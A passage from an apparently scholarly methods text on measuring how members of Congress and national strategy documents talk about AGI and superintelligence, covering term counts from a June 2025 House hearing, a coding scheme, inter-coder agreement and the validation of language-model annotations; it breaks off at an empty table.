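Ban, Park and You argue in *Hearings on the Hill* that party competition gives interest groups and party leaders opportunities to control the information that legislators receive. An organisation that wants Congress to talk about superintelligence can, like any lobby, try to get its staff invited to testify. When witnesses use AGI terms more often, the analyst should therefore check how many different witnesses account for the increase.

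### The hearing of 25 June 2025

A week before the hearing, the House Select Committee on the CCP announced in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) that the three witnesses would be Beall, Clark and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence research institute. The hearing lasted 100 minutes.

The counting rule here is to count every spoken "AGI", "ASI", "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", including those in quotations and in the names of bills. Where a speaker gives both the full term and its abbreviation, each counts. Nobody mentioned adjusted gross income, so there are no false matches to remove. A hand count of the transcript gives 23 hits:

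| Speaker | Role | AGI, in full or abbreviated | ASI or superintelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill Tokuda | member, Democrat | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | ranking member, Democrat | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ritchie Torres | member, Democrat | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Neal Dunn | member, Republican | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **All members** | | **11** | **5** | **16** |
| Mark Beall | witness | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Jack Clark | witness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
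| Thomas Mahnken | witness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All witnesses** | | **2** | **5** | **7** |

If a full term and the abbreviation right after it count as one mention instead of two, the total drops from 23 to 19 and the members' share from 16 to 13. Neither rule is wrong, but a count is hard to compare with others unless its rule is published with it.

The written statements have to be counted separately. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) and *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (Mahnken, 2025) contain none of the four terms. Beall's prepared remarks contain eight uses, all of them "ASI" or "superintelligence". Adding those eight to the 23 would count the same sentences twice, because he read much of the text aloud. The transcript has only a bracketed note in place of each written statement, so a program that searches it finds only the spoken words.

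Clark's later written answers to Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens contain no hits either. The transcript does not list Stevens as present. Tokuda had asked the panel to answer in writing whether a loss of control by any state could produce "an independent AGI or ASI actor", but Clark did not answer her question in that document.

More than two thirds of the spoken hits came from members, so the vocabulary did not come only from witnesses. Krishnamoorthi used it before any witness had spoken, though he or his staff may have read the witnesses' statements, which are submitted in advance. Tokuda attributed her first mention of superintelligence to Beall's testimony.

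The members' hits are also very concentrated, with Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda accounting for 13 of the 16. All of Krishnamoorthi's come from his opening statement, and one is a quotation about an OpenAI scientist who wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Tokuda's all come from the end of her five minutes. Of the 14 members who spoke, seven from each party, ten used none of the terms. Democrats produced 15 of the 16 hits, but one hearing in which four members used the terms is very little evidence about the parties.

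Some of the most relevant passages produce no hits. Clark gave a date for powerful AI in his opening statement and repeated it, in roughly the same form, to Darin LaHood and Ro Khanna, but none of these statements is counted. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked how the United States could use automated AI research while keeping China from doing the same. Beall replied that an "AGI-level system" able to build its own successors was the red line. The hit therefore went to Beall, although Moran had raised the subject. By this count, Dunn's passing reference to "the AGI world" scores higher than Moran's much more specific question.

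### Two readings of the same transcript

Transformer judged from the quality of the questions that Washington was waking up to AGI. It named seven members, only three of whom had used any of the four terms, and it left out Torres, who had used at least one. It cited Moran on automated research, Khanna on outside checks of safety standards, and Moulton on an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the military use of AI.

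Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, heard mostly race rhetoric in the hearing. He treated Torres's remarks about ASI as an example of it, but he was grateful for Tokuda's and only found it odd that she had asked two other questions first. So he, too, was judging how members used the words. He also complained that even the better parts were scattered through a hearing mostly about ordinary economic and security questions.

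The count supports him on that last point. At about 150 words a minute, 100 minutes of talk is roughly 15,000 words. There were 23 hits in that total, from five of the 17 people who spoke, so most of the hearing was about something else. The count doesn't refute Transformer's claim, which was about change. Testing that claim requires counting earlier hearings under the same rule, including those of spring 2023, which Transformer mentions as a previous wave of interest.

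Thezvi also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called this the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". That may be true, but it is a judgement, and the quoted passages, Transformer and thezvi give no counts for other hearings. *What Washington Says About AGI* counted people rather than mentions, so it cannot serve as a baseline for the 23 hits. Anyone who wants a baseline will probably have to count the mentions in earlier transcripts.

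### Four measures

Suppose that an analyst has counted two years of AI hearings, with these invented results:

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Words of transcript | 2 million | 6 million |
| Raw hits | 60 | 180 |
| Hits per million words | 30 | 30 |
| AI hearings with at least one hit | 20 of 100 (20%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |
| Distinct members who used a term | 12 | 24 |

Raw hits have tripled, which would make a good headline. But the text has tripled as well, and the rate is hits divided by words:

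- Year 1: 60 / 2,000,000 = 30 per million
- Year 2: 180 / 6,000,000 = 30 per million

Congress talked about AI three times as much, and AGI remained the same small share of that talk. The number of hits therefore rose, but a smaller share of hearings contained one. Twice as many members used one of the terms.

The answer also depends on the denominator. If hearings on all subjects produced 60 million words each year, the rate across all hearings rose from one to three per million. That increase reflects the growth in AI hearings, which is itself a sign of attention. The flat rate of 30 per million within AI hearings shows that their content didn't shift towards AGI. Both rates are correct, but an analyst who publishes only one should explain what it measures.

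She also has to decide which hearings count as AI hearings, because the subject comes up across Congress. The House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025) records a hearing on trade secrets and the "global AI arms race", held seven weeks before the China committee's. Defence and labour hearings may spend half an hour on AI without mentioning it in their titles. One workable rule is to include any hearing in which "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appears at least 20 times per 10,000 words. Since September 2026 the list of terms also needs "SI" and "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch's sense. The rule should not select hearings because they mention AGI, as that would push the share of hearings that mention it towards 100%.

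A single hearing can change the rate substantially. The June 2025 hearing had about 1,500 hits per million words, about 50 times the rate in the example. Adding it to the invented first year would bring the total to 83 hits in 2.015 million words, raising the rate by more than a third to 41 per million.

For the same reason, the usual margins of error are too narrow. If the 60 hits in year 1 were independent of one another, chance alone would give a 95% margin of about 15 either way. But hits arrive in clusters, because one speaker who likes the term uses it repeatedly and others pick it up. A rough correction treats each hearing as a single event and adds up the squares of the hearings' hits:

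margin ≈ 1.96 × √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

Here h is the number of hits in each hearing. If one hearing supplied 23 of the 60 hits, eighteen supplied two each and another supplied one, the margin is about 48. A rise from 60 to 90 would look significant under the first calculation but not the second. The analyst can get a similar margin by drawing whole hearings at random, with replacement, a thousand times and recomputing the total each time.

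Counting distinct members avoids much of this problem, since Tokuda counts once whether she says "AGI" once or seven times. It is probably the best single measure of uptake, but it still needs a denominator, because more hearings give more members the chance to speak. If 12 of the 150 members who spoke at AI hearings used a term in year 1, and 24 of 300 did in year 2, the count doubled only because twice as many members spoke, and the share stayed at 8%.

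### What the record omits

All of these measures leave out anything that nobody transcribed. In April 2026, for example, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power," at which members voiced fears about chatbots and deepfakes. A roundtable is not a formal hearing and may leave no official transcript. Public knowledge of this one comes largely from press coverage and members' own accounts.

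According to AP, the discussion turned to whether AI could dwarf every other challenge facing the country. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place and imagined the house on fire ten years later. Many members worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because it appeared able to hack banks and government agencies.

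AP's report contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". Members may have used the words in parts of the meeting that it does not quote, but Crane's question would add no hits even if a full transcript existed. Without a transcript, the roundtable is also missing from the denominator, so the analyst cannot see that there was a relevant meeting with no hits. A separate list of informal events, with press reports attached, helps when the analyst reads it alongside the counts without adding the two together.

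Much of what members learn about AI also reaches them in private. The June 2025 transcript contains some evidence of this. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark about an experiment with his diary and said he knew of it because "you told us in a previous meeting". Dunn greeted Clark by his first name and cited his newsletter. Clark offered to discuss energy with Moran in more detail in private. At least two of the members had therefore met a witness before he testified, and any effect he had on their views may predate the record.

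Closed meetings sometimes leave a partial public record. Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, discussed AGI and superintelligence under the heading "Fears About God-Like AI" for the Senate's December 2023 forum on "doomsday scenarios". Schumer's Senate website has a copy of the statement. But it contains only an invited speaker's words, and a study of uptake would need the senators' reactions.

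Classified hearings are even harder to count. Ban and colleagues say their data for the most recent years are incomplete, partly because the government may not yet have declassified some hearings. In June 2025, Beall urged Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control and for use as weapons. If Congress did so, members would probably discuss the most alarming results in closed sessions.

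## Coding what speakers assert about AGI and when they expect it

A word count gives every mention the same weight. At the June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi's claim that China was pushing to dominate AGI and Dunn's passing reference to "the AGI world" each counted once. To find out what speakers assert, a coder, who can be a person or a language model, has to read each passage and record its content under a fixed set of written rules called a codebook.

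### A codebook for AGI claims

The unit of coding is the statement, which is the sentence containing the search hit plus any neighbouring sentences the coder needs to understand it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach's hand-coded study of Senate hearings, uses the same unit, and most of its passages were about three lines long. A single sentence is often too short, because speakers may state a claim in one sentence and reject it in the next.

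Each statement already carries its speaker's name and role. The coder adds seven fields:

| Field | What to record | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | assert, doubt, reject, ask, report, or no claim | This covers only the claim that AGI, superintelligence or a comparable capability will arrive. Code what the speaker says and ignore what the wording takes for granted. |
| Whose claim | the speaker's own, or that of a named person, group or document | A script that the speaker reads out as her own statement is her own claim. |
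| Danger | rival state, loss of control, misuse, job loss, other, none | Record every danger that the statement connects with the capability. |
| Event | the speaker's words, then AGI, superintelligence, automated AI research or other | Keep the speaker's definition if there is one. |
| Date | earliest and latest year | Convert relative dates using the date of the hearing. |
| Probability | the number or phrase used | Never turn "could" into a number. |
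| Cited source | the person, company or document that the speaker relies on | Write "none" if the speaker names nobody. |

Stance and danger need separate fields because a senator can doubt that AGI is near and still fear it. The "whose claim" and "cited source" fields also record different things. A member who says "AGI will arrive by 2029, as the engineers tell us" is making the claim herself and citing the engineers as her source. If she says "the engineers tell us 2029, and I have no idea", she is only reporting the engineers' claim.

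Conditional statements are hard to code. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told senators that "if we succeed", the benefits could be enormous, and he put their cash value at $14 quadrillion or more. He did not assert that anyone will build AGI, so the stance is "no claim". Russell's sentence also shows why coders should work from transcripts. Leach's quotation of it includes the words "in building AGI" in square brackets, which she added to clarify his meaning.

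Few timeline claims include an event, a date and a probability. Kokotajlo's 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 has all three. Clark's statement that powerful AI could arrive in late 2026 or early 2027 has no probability, so a coder who entered 50% would be inventing data. According to Leach, Senator Richard Blumenthal thought that "superhuman AI" might be only "a couple of years away". The hearings she covers ran from 2023 to 2024, so his phrase means 2025 or 2026, depending on when he said it.

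The analyst should compare horizons as well as dates. The horizon is the predicted year minus the year the speaker made the prediction. If members say "two years" in 2023 and again in 2026, the predicted date moves from 2025 to 2028 but the horizon stays the same, so these statements are not evidence that members think AGI is getting closer.

### Four real quotations

*What Washington Says About AGI* collected statements by members of Congress, including these four:

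| Speaker | Words | Stance | Whose claim | Danger | Event and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill Tokuda, Democrat | asks whether a loss of control could create "an independent AGI or ASI actor" | ask | own | loss of control | AGI or superintelligence, no date |
| Brad Sherman, Democrat | "in our lifetime we will see new species possessing intelligence which surpasses our own" | assert | own | loss of control | superintelligence, "in our lifetime" |
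| Pete Ricketts, Republican | on the finish line of the AI race: "it may be achieving Artificial General Intelligence" | no claim | own | rival state | AGI, no date |
| Don Beyer, Democrat | "We're very far from artificial general intelligence" | report | "many in the industry" | loss of control | AGI, "very far" |

None of the four statements includes a probability. Tokuda's is the easiest to code because she names the danger in her question. Sherman uses none of the search terms, so coders would see his statement only if someone found it by reading. He then said that things had not gone well for the Neanderthals when a more intelligent species arrived. The closest available code for that is "loss of control", although he may have meant replacement. "In our lifetime" can't be coded as a year because it implies a later date for a listener aged 20 than for one aged 70.

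Ricketts's statement is harder to code. He suggests that AGI may be where the race ends, which takes for granted that someone can reach it, and a coder could reasonably call that an assertion. Coders record "no claim" because the rule is to ignore what the wording takes for granted, and they treat Dunn's "AGI world" the same way. Another researcher might prefer the opposite rule, but the codebook needs one or the other because two coders will otherwise disagree on such cases.

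Beyer's statement is the hard one to code. In the sentence quoted in the table, he was voicing what people in the industry say, so a coder who sees only that sentence will wrongly record him as thinking AGI is far off. He introduced it with "Blah. That's not real." and then said that he did not want to be calmed down by people who didn't take the risk seriously. So he reports their doubt about AGI but rejects it as a reason not to worry. It would also be a mistake to record him as asserting that AGI is near, since he could think it distant and still want Congress to prepare. The danger code comes from the industry's supposed reply that people "can always unplug it", which makes sense only as an answer to fears about control. It is safest to split the statement into two rows, one for the industry's claim and one for Beyer's own. The published quotation also contains an ellipsis, and a careful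 coder would look up the missing words.

### Agreement between coders

Two people who apply a codebook independently will sometimes disagree, and the rate at which they do so shows how well the rules work. Plain percentage agreement flatters the result, because coders also agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

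Suppose two coders each read 200 statements and decide whether the speaker asserts that AGI is coming. Each says yes to 51 of them, with these invented results:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 36 | 15 |
| **Coder A: no** | 15 | 134 |

They agree on 170 of 200, or 85%. Two coders who handed out 51 yeses at random would both say yes 6.5% of the time (0.255 × 0.255) and both say no 55.5% of the time (0.745 × 0.745). That makes 62% agreement by chance. So:

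kappa = (0.85 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.23 / 0.38 ≈ 0.61

This falls on the border between moderate and substantial agreement on a widely used scale. In the table, at least one coder said yes to 66 statements, but both said yes to only 36 of them (55%). The 85% agreement came mostly from statements that obviously asserted nothing.

Researchers should calculate kappa separately for each field, because coders will probably agree almost perfectly on dates and much less on dangers, and an average would hide the difference. With three or more coders, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance given the overall mix of labels.

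High agreement between coders may depend on things they told each other. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for statements about European Council summits. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original coders had presumably settled the hard cases in conversation without writing down all the answers. Researchers who want others to be able to repeat an AGI study should therefore test its codebook on outside coders before publishing it.

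Tai and Li also offer a procedure for disagreements between a model and a human coder. The researcher rereads the codebook and asks whether the written rule settles the case:

- If the rule clearly supports the human label, the model made an error.
- If the rule supports the model's label, the human label is suspect.
- If the rule is vague or contradicts another rule, the researcher should rewrite it.
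- If settling the case would take a new criterion, the researcher has to decide what she wants to measure.

Researchers read five to ten cases for each pattern of error and revise only rules that fail repeatedly. They then test the new wording on documents not used in the revision. Leftover categories need particular care. With a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, the model did worst on "Other". The equivalent here is "no claim", so the codebook should define when to use it (for bill titles, conditionals and things taken for granted) rather than leave it for whatever doesn't fit.

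Language models sometimes code texts as well as people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Its three authors, all doctoral students, and 13 language models applied the same codebooks without discussing hard cases. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. The models also disagreed among themselves on the texts that divided the humans, which suggests that the texts or the rules were ambiguous. Clearer rules raised agreement among all the coders, both human and model.

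The analyst can therefore find hard passages with little effort by running three or four models over everything and sending the passages on which they differ to human coders. Beyer's statement might well be among them. However, that study used yes-or-no questions, and coding seven fields with several values each leaves more room for error.

### Two models score Congress

*What Washington Says About AGI* is the most ambitious attempt so far to code the views of every member of Congress on AGI. It used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each current member's public statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score how "AGI-pilled" each member was, how much they worried about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how far competition with China drove their views. It then plotted these scores against ratings of each member's ideology. Repeating the whole process would cost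 roughly $300.

Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the author left them off the plots. Many have probably never been asked, so it would be wrong to count them as sceptics.

The post names 21 members as AGI-pilled: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. This fits the author's finding that taking AGI seriously has no obvious partisan pattern. Most members at the top of the scale for concern about a risk to humanity were Democrats, though the rest of that plot looked mostly like noise. The parties differed more clearly on China. The five listed members described as concerned only about losing an AI race to China are all Republicans. The author also notes that three of the members strongest on AI safety, Bill Foster, Ted Lieu and Beyer, have some technical training.

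Some of the quotations printed beside the names support the label better than others. Only three of the 21 members (Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Ricketts) have a quotation that mentions AGI by name. Sherman's describes AGI without naming it. Beyer's is about existential risk, and his remark about AGI comes later in the post. The entry for Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, quotes him calling AI "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", but someone who expected only better software could say that too. Under the codebook above, his quotation would get "no claim". GPT-4o may have seen stronger statements by the same members, since the full set is in a separate data file, but a reader can't tell from the list alone.

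The author acknowledged that summarising beliefs is subjective and noisy, that politicians change their minds, and that AI had written much of the code with little checking. The author compared many of the quotations with their originals and found that very few were invented, though Claude had made a minor mistake in at least one case. GPT-4o's scores looked reasonable in spot checks.

A commenter also asked how the author had calibrated the scores, because models have a poor record at scoring texts on a numerical scale. The author replied that the scores contained much more signal than noise, and described a remedy, which is to average all the scores the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. If GPT-4o assigns a 70% probability to a score of 90 and a 30% probability to a score of 30, the member's score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72.

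Good evidence supports both sides of that exchange. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models score qualities that come in degrees. It used three sets of texts that people had already compared in pairs: survey answers expressing fear of immigration, negative campaign advertisements, and statements by House committee members in hearings, which coders had judged for grandstanding. Models that gave a score directly tended to use only a few numbers. One gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8 on a nine-point scale. Different models agreed moderately at best. Probability weighting usually helped, which supports the author's remedy, but it did little when a model assigned nearly all the probability to one score.

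Heaping is especially likely on scales from 0 to 100. *What Washington Says About AGI* used a 0 to 100 scale for China, with descriptions only at 0, 50 and 100, and remarks on the plot's strange distribution, which heaping may explain.

The result for grandstanding matters most here because it also concerns how members of Congress use their words in a hearing. Licht and colleagues measured how closely each model's ranking matched the human one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The best prompted models reached 0.92 for negative advertisements and 0.87 for fear of immigration, but only 0.66 for grandstanding. A smaller model they trained on all the available human comparisons reached 0.78. Part of the shortfall could come from the human coders, who may also find grandstanding hard to judge. Being "AGI-pilled" looks at least as hard to judge, so small differences between members' scores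 probably mean little.

Another commenter, who had recently started working in policy, pointed out that the data record what members say in public, which may differ from what they believe and how they vote. Better scoring would not fix this limitation. A member can voice concern about a problem and still oppose every bill that addresses it, since every bill has some flaw to object to.

A third objection was that the plot's U shape might only reflect how few moderates Congress has. Moderates seemed less worried about a risk to humanity than members at either extreme. But if there were 200 members on each wing and 40 in the middle, with 5% of every group worried, the plot would show ten worried members on each side and two in the centre, even though moderates were just as likely to be worried. The author accepted that this was possible but still suspected that the U was real, without claiming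 strong evidence. Comparing the share of worried members in each group would be a better test than looking at the dots.

### Six Senate hearings coded by hand

Leach studied far less material in much more depth. The six hearings she analyzed had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. She first listed the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped statements into themes and wrote memos on the beliefs about AI that participants shared.

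She found three such beliefs, which industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values and interests. The belief in inevitability is close to a timeline claim, though it has no date. Blumenthal said at one hearing that he didn't think a pause in AI development would happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush.

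Her most useful finding for a coder is that senators often dropped the caveats from what witnesses had told them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company hoped to build tools that might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not do so. At a later hearing, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among "enormously productive uses". A list of matching phrases would show that Blumenthal had picked up Altman's example, but the codebook also records that he presented Altman's hope as something closer to fact.

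The survey of Congress could not have detected this, because GPT-4o scored members one at a time and never compared a senator's words with those of the witness testifying. Leach's approach also has weaknesses. She was the only author and doesn't report any measure of agreement between coders. She says participants "frequently" voiced these beliefs but doesn't count how often. She was looking for industry influence, which made her more likely to notice it. She also counts industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants, although 21 people testified. Her examples are convincing evidence that senators sometimes drop qualifications, but they can't show how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common.

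### Correcting a model with a validation sample

An analyst who wants rates over many years will need a model to do most of the reading, and she will have to measure its errors with a validation sample, a set of passages drawn at random and coded by people. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, regard this sample as indispensable. When they changed only the model or the wording of the prompt, estimates in finance and political economy changed in size, statistical significance and even direction. Without human labels, they could not tell which version was right. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, also note that commercial models give varying results when used to score AI legislation.

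Suppose that a model labels 30% of 10,000 passages as endorsing AGI claims, meaning that the speaker asserts them in her own voice. People then code a random 200 without seeing the model's labels. In that sample the model says 30% and the people say 20%. The correction is:

corrected share = model's share overall + (people's share in sample − model's share in sample)

= 30% + (20% − 30%) = 20%

In this case the corrected estimate equals the people's figure, but the two can differ because random samples vary. If the sample had happened to contain more endorsements, the model might have coded 33% of it as endorsements and the people 22%. The corrected estimate would then be 30% + (22% − 33%) = 19%, which is below the people's 22% because the model's full run shows that endorsements were unusually common in the sample.

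The model helps more when it is more accurate. Suppose that in the original sample it wrongly labelled 24 passages as endorsements and missed 4 real ones. It would be right on 172 of 200 passages, or 86%, but its count of endorsements would be 50% too high. The people's labels alone give a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, and adding 10,000 machine labels and correcting for the model's errors reduces that only to about 5.0. If the model were wrong on only 3% of passages, the margin would fall to about 2.4 points.

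Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, generalise this idea so that it works in regressions, for example of endorsement on party and year. They call the method design-based supervised learning. Each passage gets an adjusted value:

adjusted value = prediction + (*R* / *π*) × (human label − prediction)

*R* is 1 if people coded the passage and 0 if they didn't, and *π* is the probability that the passage had of entering the sample. For passages that nobody coded, the second part disappears and only the prediction remains. In the example *π* is 200/10,000, or 0.02, so each error that the coders found counts 50 times, standing in for the similar errors they never saw. The model's 3,000 endorsements include 20 too many in the sample, and 3,000 − 50 × 20 = 2,000, which is again 20%. (In the full method the prediction comes from a further statistical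 model, which the researcher trains on the hand-coded passages.)

The method works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the analyst knows *π*, the probability that a passage is chosen for hand-coding, and it is above zero for every passage. She can therefore sample some groups more heavily. If Republicans supply a fifth of the passages, she can still give them half of the validation sample, and the formula corrects for the difference. She cannot apply an old sample to passages that had no chance of being in it, so she must also hand-code some passages from transcripts that arrive late.

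All of this assumes that the human labels are correct, which Nakamura and colleagues question. In the kappa illustration, both coders said yes to 18% of the statements, and at least one said yes to 33%. If the disputed statements can be read either way, the result should be reported as a range from 18% to 33%, which is much wider than the sampling margin. Nakamura and colleagues propose such bounds, using disagreement among models to estimate how many passages are ambiguous.

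### Errors that invent a trend

A model that overstates endorsements by ten points every year gets the level wrong but the change from year to year right. Errors that vary can create a false trend, as the tax bill did for the "AGI" context rule. In this invented example nothing changes between 2024 and 2026 except the model's mistakes:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| True share of passages endorsing AGI claims | 20% | 20% |
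| Real endorsements that the model finds | 90% | 90% |
| Other passages that it wrongly labels as endorsements | 5% | 15% |
| Share that the model reports | 22% | 30% |
| After one correction for both years together | 16% | 24% |
| After a separate correction for each year | 20% | 20% |

The model's labels show a rise of eight points that never happened. The 2026 figure is 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 15% = 30%. One possible cause is that in late 2026 a model could mistake the executive branch's "Super Intelligence" label for a claim about machines that surpass people. A single correction for both years subtracts six points from each, so the false trend remains. Removing it requires a separate validation sample for each year.

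The same thing can happen with party. If a model has learned that Republicans talk about AGI mainly as a race with China, it may read an endorsement of that view into a Republican's remark about chip exports and miss a real endorsement by a Democrat. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) offers some evidence of such shortcuts in news articles. In articles on elections and campaigns, labels from two models without task-specific training showed a link between sentiment and perceived ideology that human labels did not. A model that relies on partisan cues will make mistakes where those cues weaken, for instance when a topic becomes less partisan over time. AGI could become less partisan or more so. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) advises researchers to check a model's errors for each category, and how those errors affect the final result, before relying on its average accuracy.

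Highly accurate labels can still lead to wrong conclusions. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published studies with 18 models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. With the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, and missed effects were more common than false positives. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest for results near the threshold of significance. It ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and framing, which are closer to coding stance.

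"LLM hacking" means reaching wrong conclusions because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. One study found that a researcher who deliberately picked among models and a few rewordings of the prompt could find a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reverse the direction of 68% of the true effects. Anyone who wanted to show that one party had become alarmed about AGI could probably do it this way. Researchers can guard against this by registering the model and prompt before looking at results, and by reporting every version they tried.

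These results seem to conflict with the finding that models agree with people as well as people agree with each other. Newer models may explain some of the difference, since Baumann and colleagues used GPT-4o and its contemporaries. The two studies also measured different things. A model can match human coders on most passages and still create a false difference between parties if its few mistakes fall mainly on one of them. Ambiguous passages are unlikely to be the main cause, because Baumann and colleagues removed those on which the human coders had disagreed.

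In their tests, correction methods such as design-based supervised learning brought false positives down to the expected level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting them. With a margin of five points in each year, the analyst in the earlier example could not detect a change smaller than about seven points. Coding 800 passages a year instead of 200 would halve that threshold.

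A researcher may not need a model to code uses of AGI terms in hearings. A year of hearings might contain a few hundred hits, which two people can read and code in a week. A model would be more useful for statements like Sherman's, which contain none of the search terms, because finding them means reading everything members say about AI.

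## Reading national strategy documents

Hearings are numerous enough to compare statistically, but national strategies are not. A government may publish two or three relevant documents in one year and none in the next. The wording also goes through more review. A member of Congress can say "AGI" in her five minutes of questioning without anyone's approval, but officials from several agencies usually negotiate the text of a strategy, so any phrase in the final version is one that nobody powerful objected to.

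Strategies also have several audiences. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) went to more than 20 officials, from the vice president to the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and most of it consists of instructions to their agencies. But allies and competitors also had reason to read it, as did AI companies, whose cooperation its testing programme depends on. Wording can change with the audience. The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) predicts "economic and military benefits" for whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, while a nearly identical sentence on the plan's web page, *AI Action Plan*, has "economic and security benefits". Someone writing for the general public might well prefer the softer word, though an editor may have made the change for no deep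 reason.

Governments revise their strategies, sometimes on a fixed schedule. Russia has to review its national AI strategy every three years, as Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*. Readers can compare each new edition with an older one that has the same subject and purpose, which usually reveals more than statistics can.

Suppose that one edition never mentions AGI and the next, of equal length, mentions it three times. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, each mention would be equally likely to fall in either edition, so the probability that all three would fall in the later one is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. The count alone is therefore weak evidence of a change. But if the three mentions are in a new paragraph that gives the Department of Energy 90 days to assess a rival's progress towards AGI, a reader comparing the two editions can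 see that something has changed. A file-comparison program will mark every inserted and deleted sentence, and the analyst can then sort the changes into moved, reworded and new.

A new strategy is not in itself evidence of alarm. An October 2023 executive order required the 2024 memorandum, as the think tank CSIS points out in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. President Trump ordered the AI Action Plan during his first days in office, six months before it came out. In both cases, the publication date is weak evidence of when the drafters became concerned.

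### The procedure

The analyst should fix the list of documents before she opens any of them. Otherwise she could choose documents according to whether they mention AGI. She needs a rule for inclusion, such as every unclassified strategy, memorandum or threat assessment that a president, defence secretary or intelligence chief issued between two dates. She should also record which copy of each document she used. The official compilation's copy of the 2024 memorandum has 21 pages and a note that no original was available for checking, while CSIS describes the document as nearly 40 pages long. The layout probably explains most of the difference, so she should calculate any rate per word rather than per page.

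The researcher then searches for every string on her term list. Small differences in wording matter more here than in hearings, because a short document offers few chances of a match. In the June 2026 order on advanced AI, "frontier AI" returns nothing, but "frontier model" returns seven hits.

She reads every hit and every passage about what AI may become, even if the passage contains no search term. The 2024 memorandum never uses "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", but it orders tests of whether models can "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". The second phrase comes close to describing recursive self-improvement, but none of the search terms listed for that concept would find it.

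For each passage she records four things:

- whether the text defines the term
- whether it gives a date
- whether it ties the capability to an adversary
- whether it attaches a task or a budget

Two invented examples show what this adds to a count. One strategy contains the line "AGI may transform our world". Another instructs the energy department to report within 120 days on whether China could build AGI, "meaning AI that can do any remote job", before 2030. A search for "AGI" finds one hit in each, but only the second has any of the four features. It has a definition, a date, an adversary and a task, though no money.

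A date in a strategy document is a timeline claim only if it forecasts when a capability will arrive. The 2024 memorandum sets many deadlines for agencies, from 30 to 540 days, but never predicts when any AI capability will arrive. It says that predicting technological change with certainty "is impossible", and adds only that AI may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose. China's 2017 AI strategy set 2025 as the target year for major breakthroughs in the basic theory of AI, a target that officials may or may not have expected to meet.

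A task with its own funding is stronger evidence of priority than a task without it, although an unfunded task still takes staff time. The memorandum's tasks are "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard clause, so agencies had to find the money elsewhere.

### The table of documents

The table gives the procedure's results for nine national documents and the June 2026 order. Where a text contains no AGI terms, the other columns describe its closest language, which is about "frontier" models. "Not examined" means that there is no count, which is different from a count of zero.

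| Document | Uses of AGI or superintelligence | Definition | Date of arrival | Adversary | Task or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
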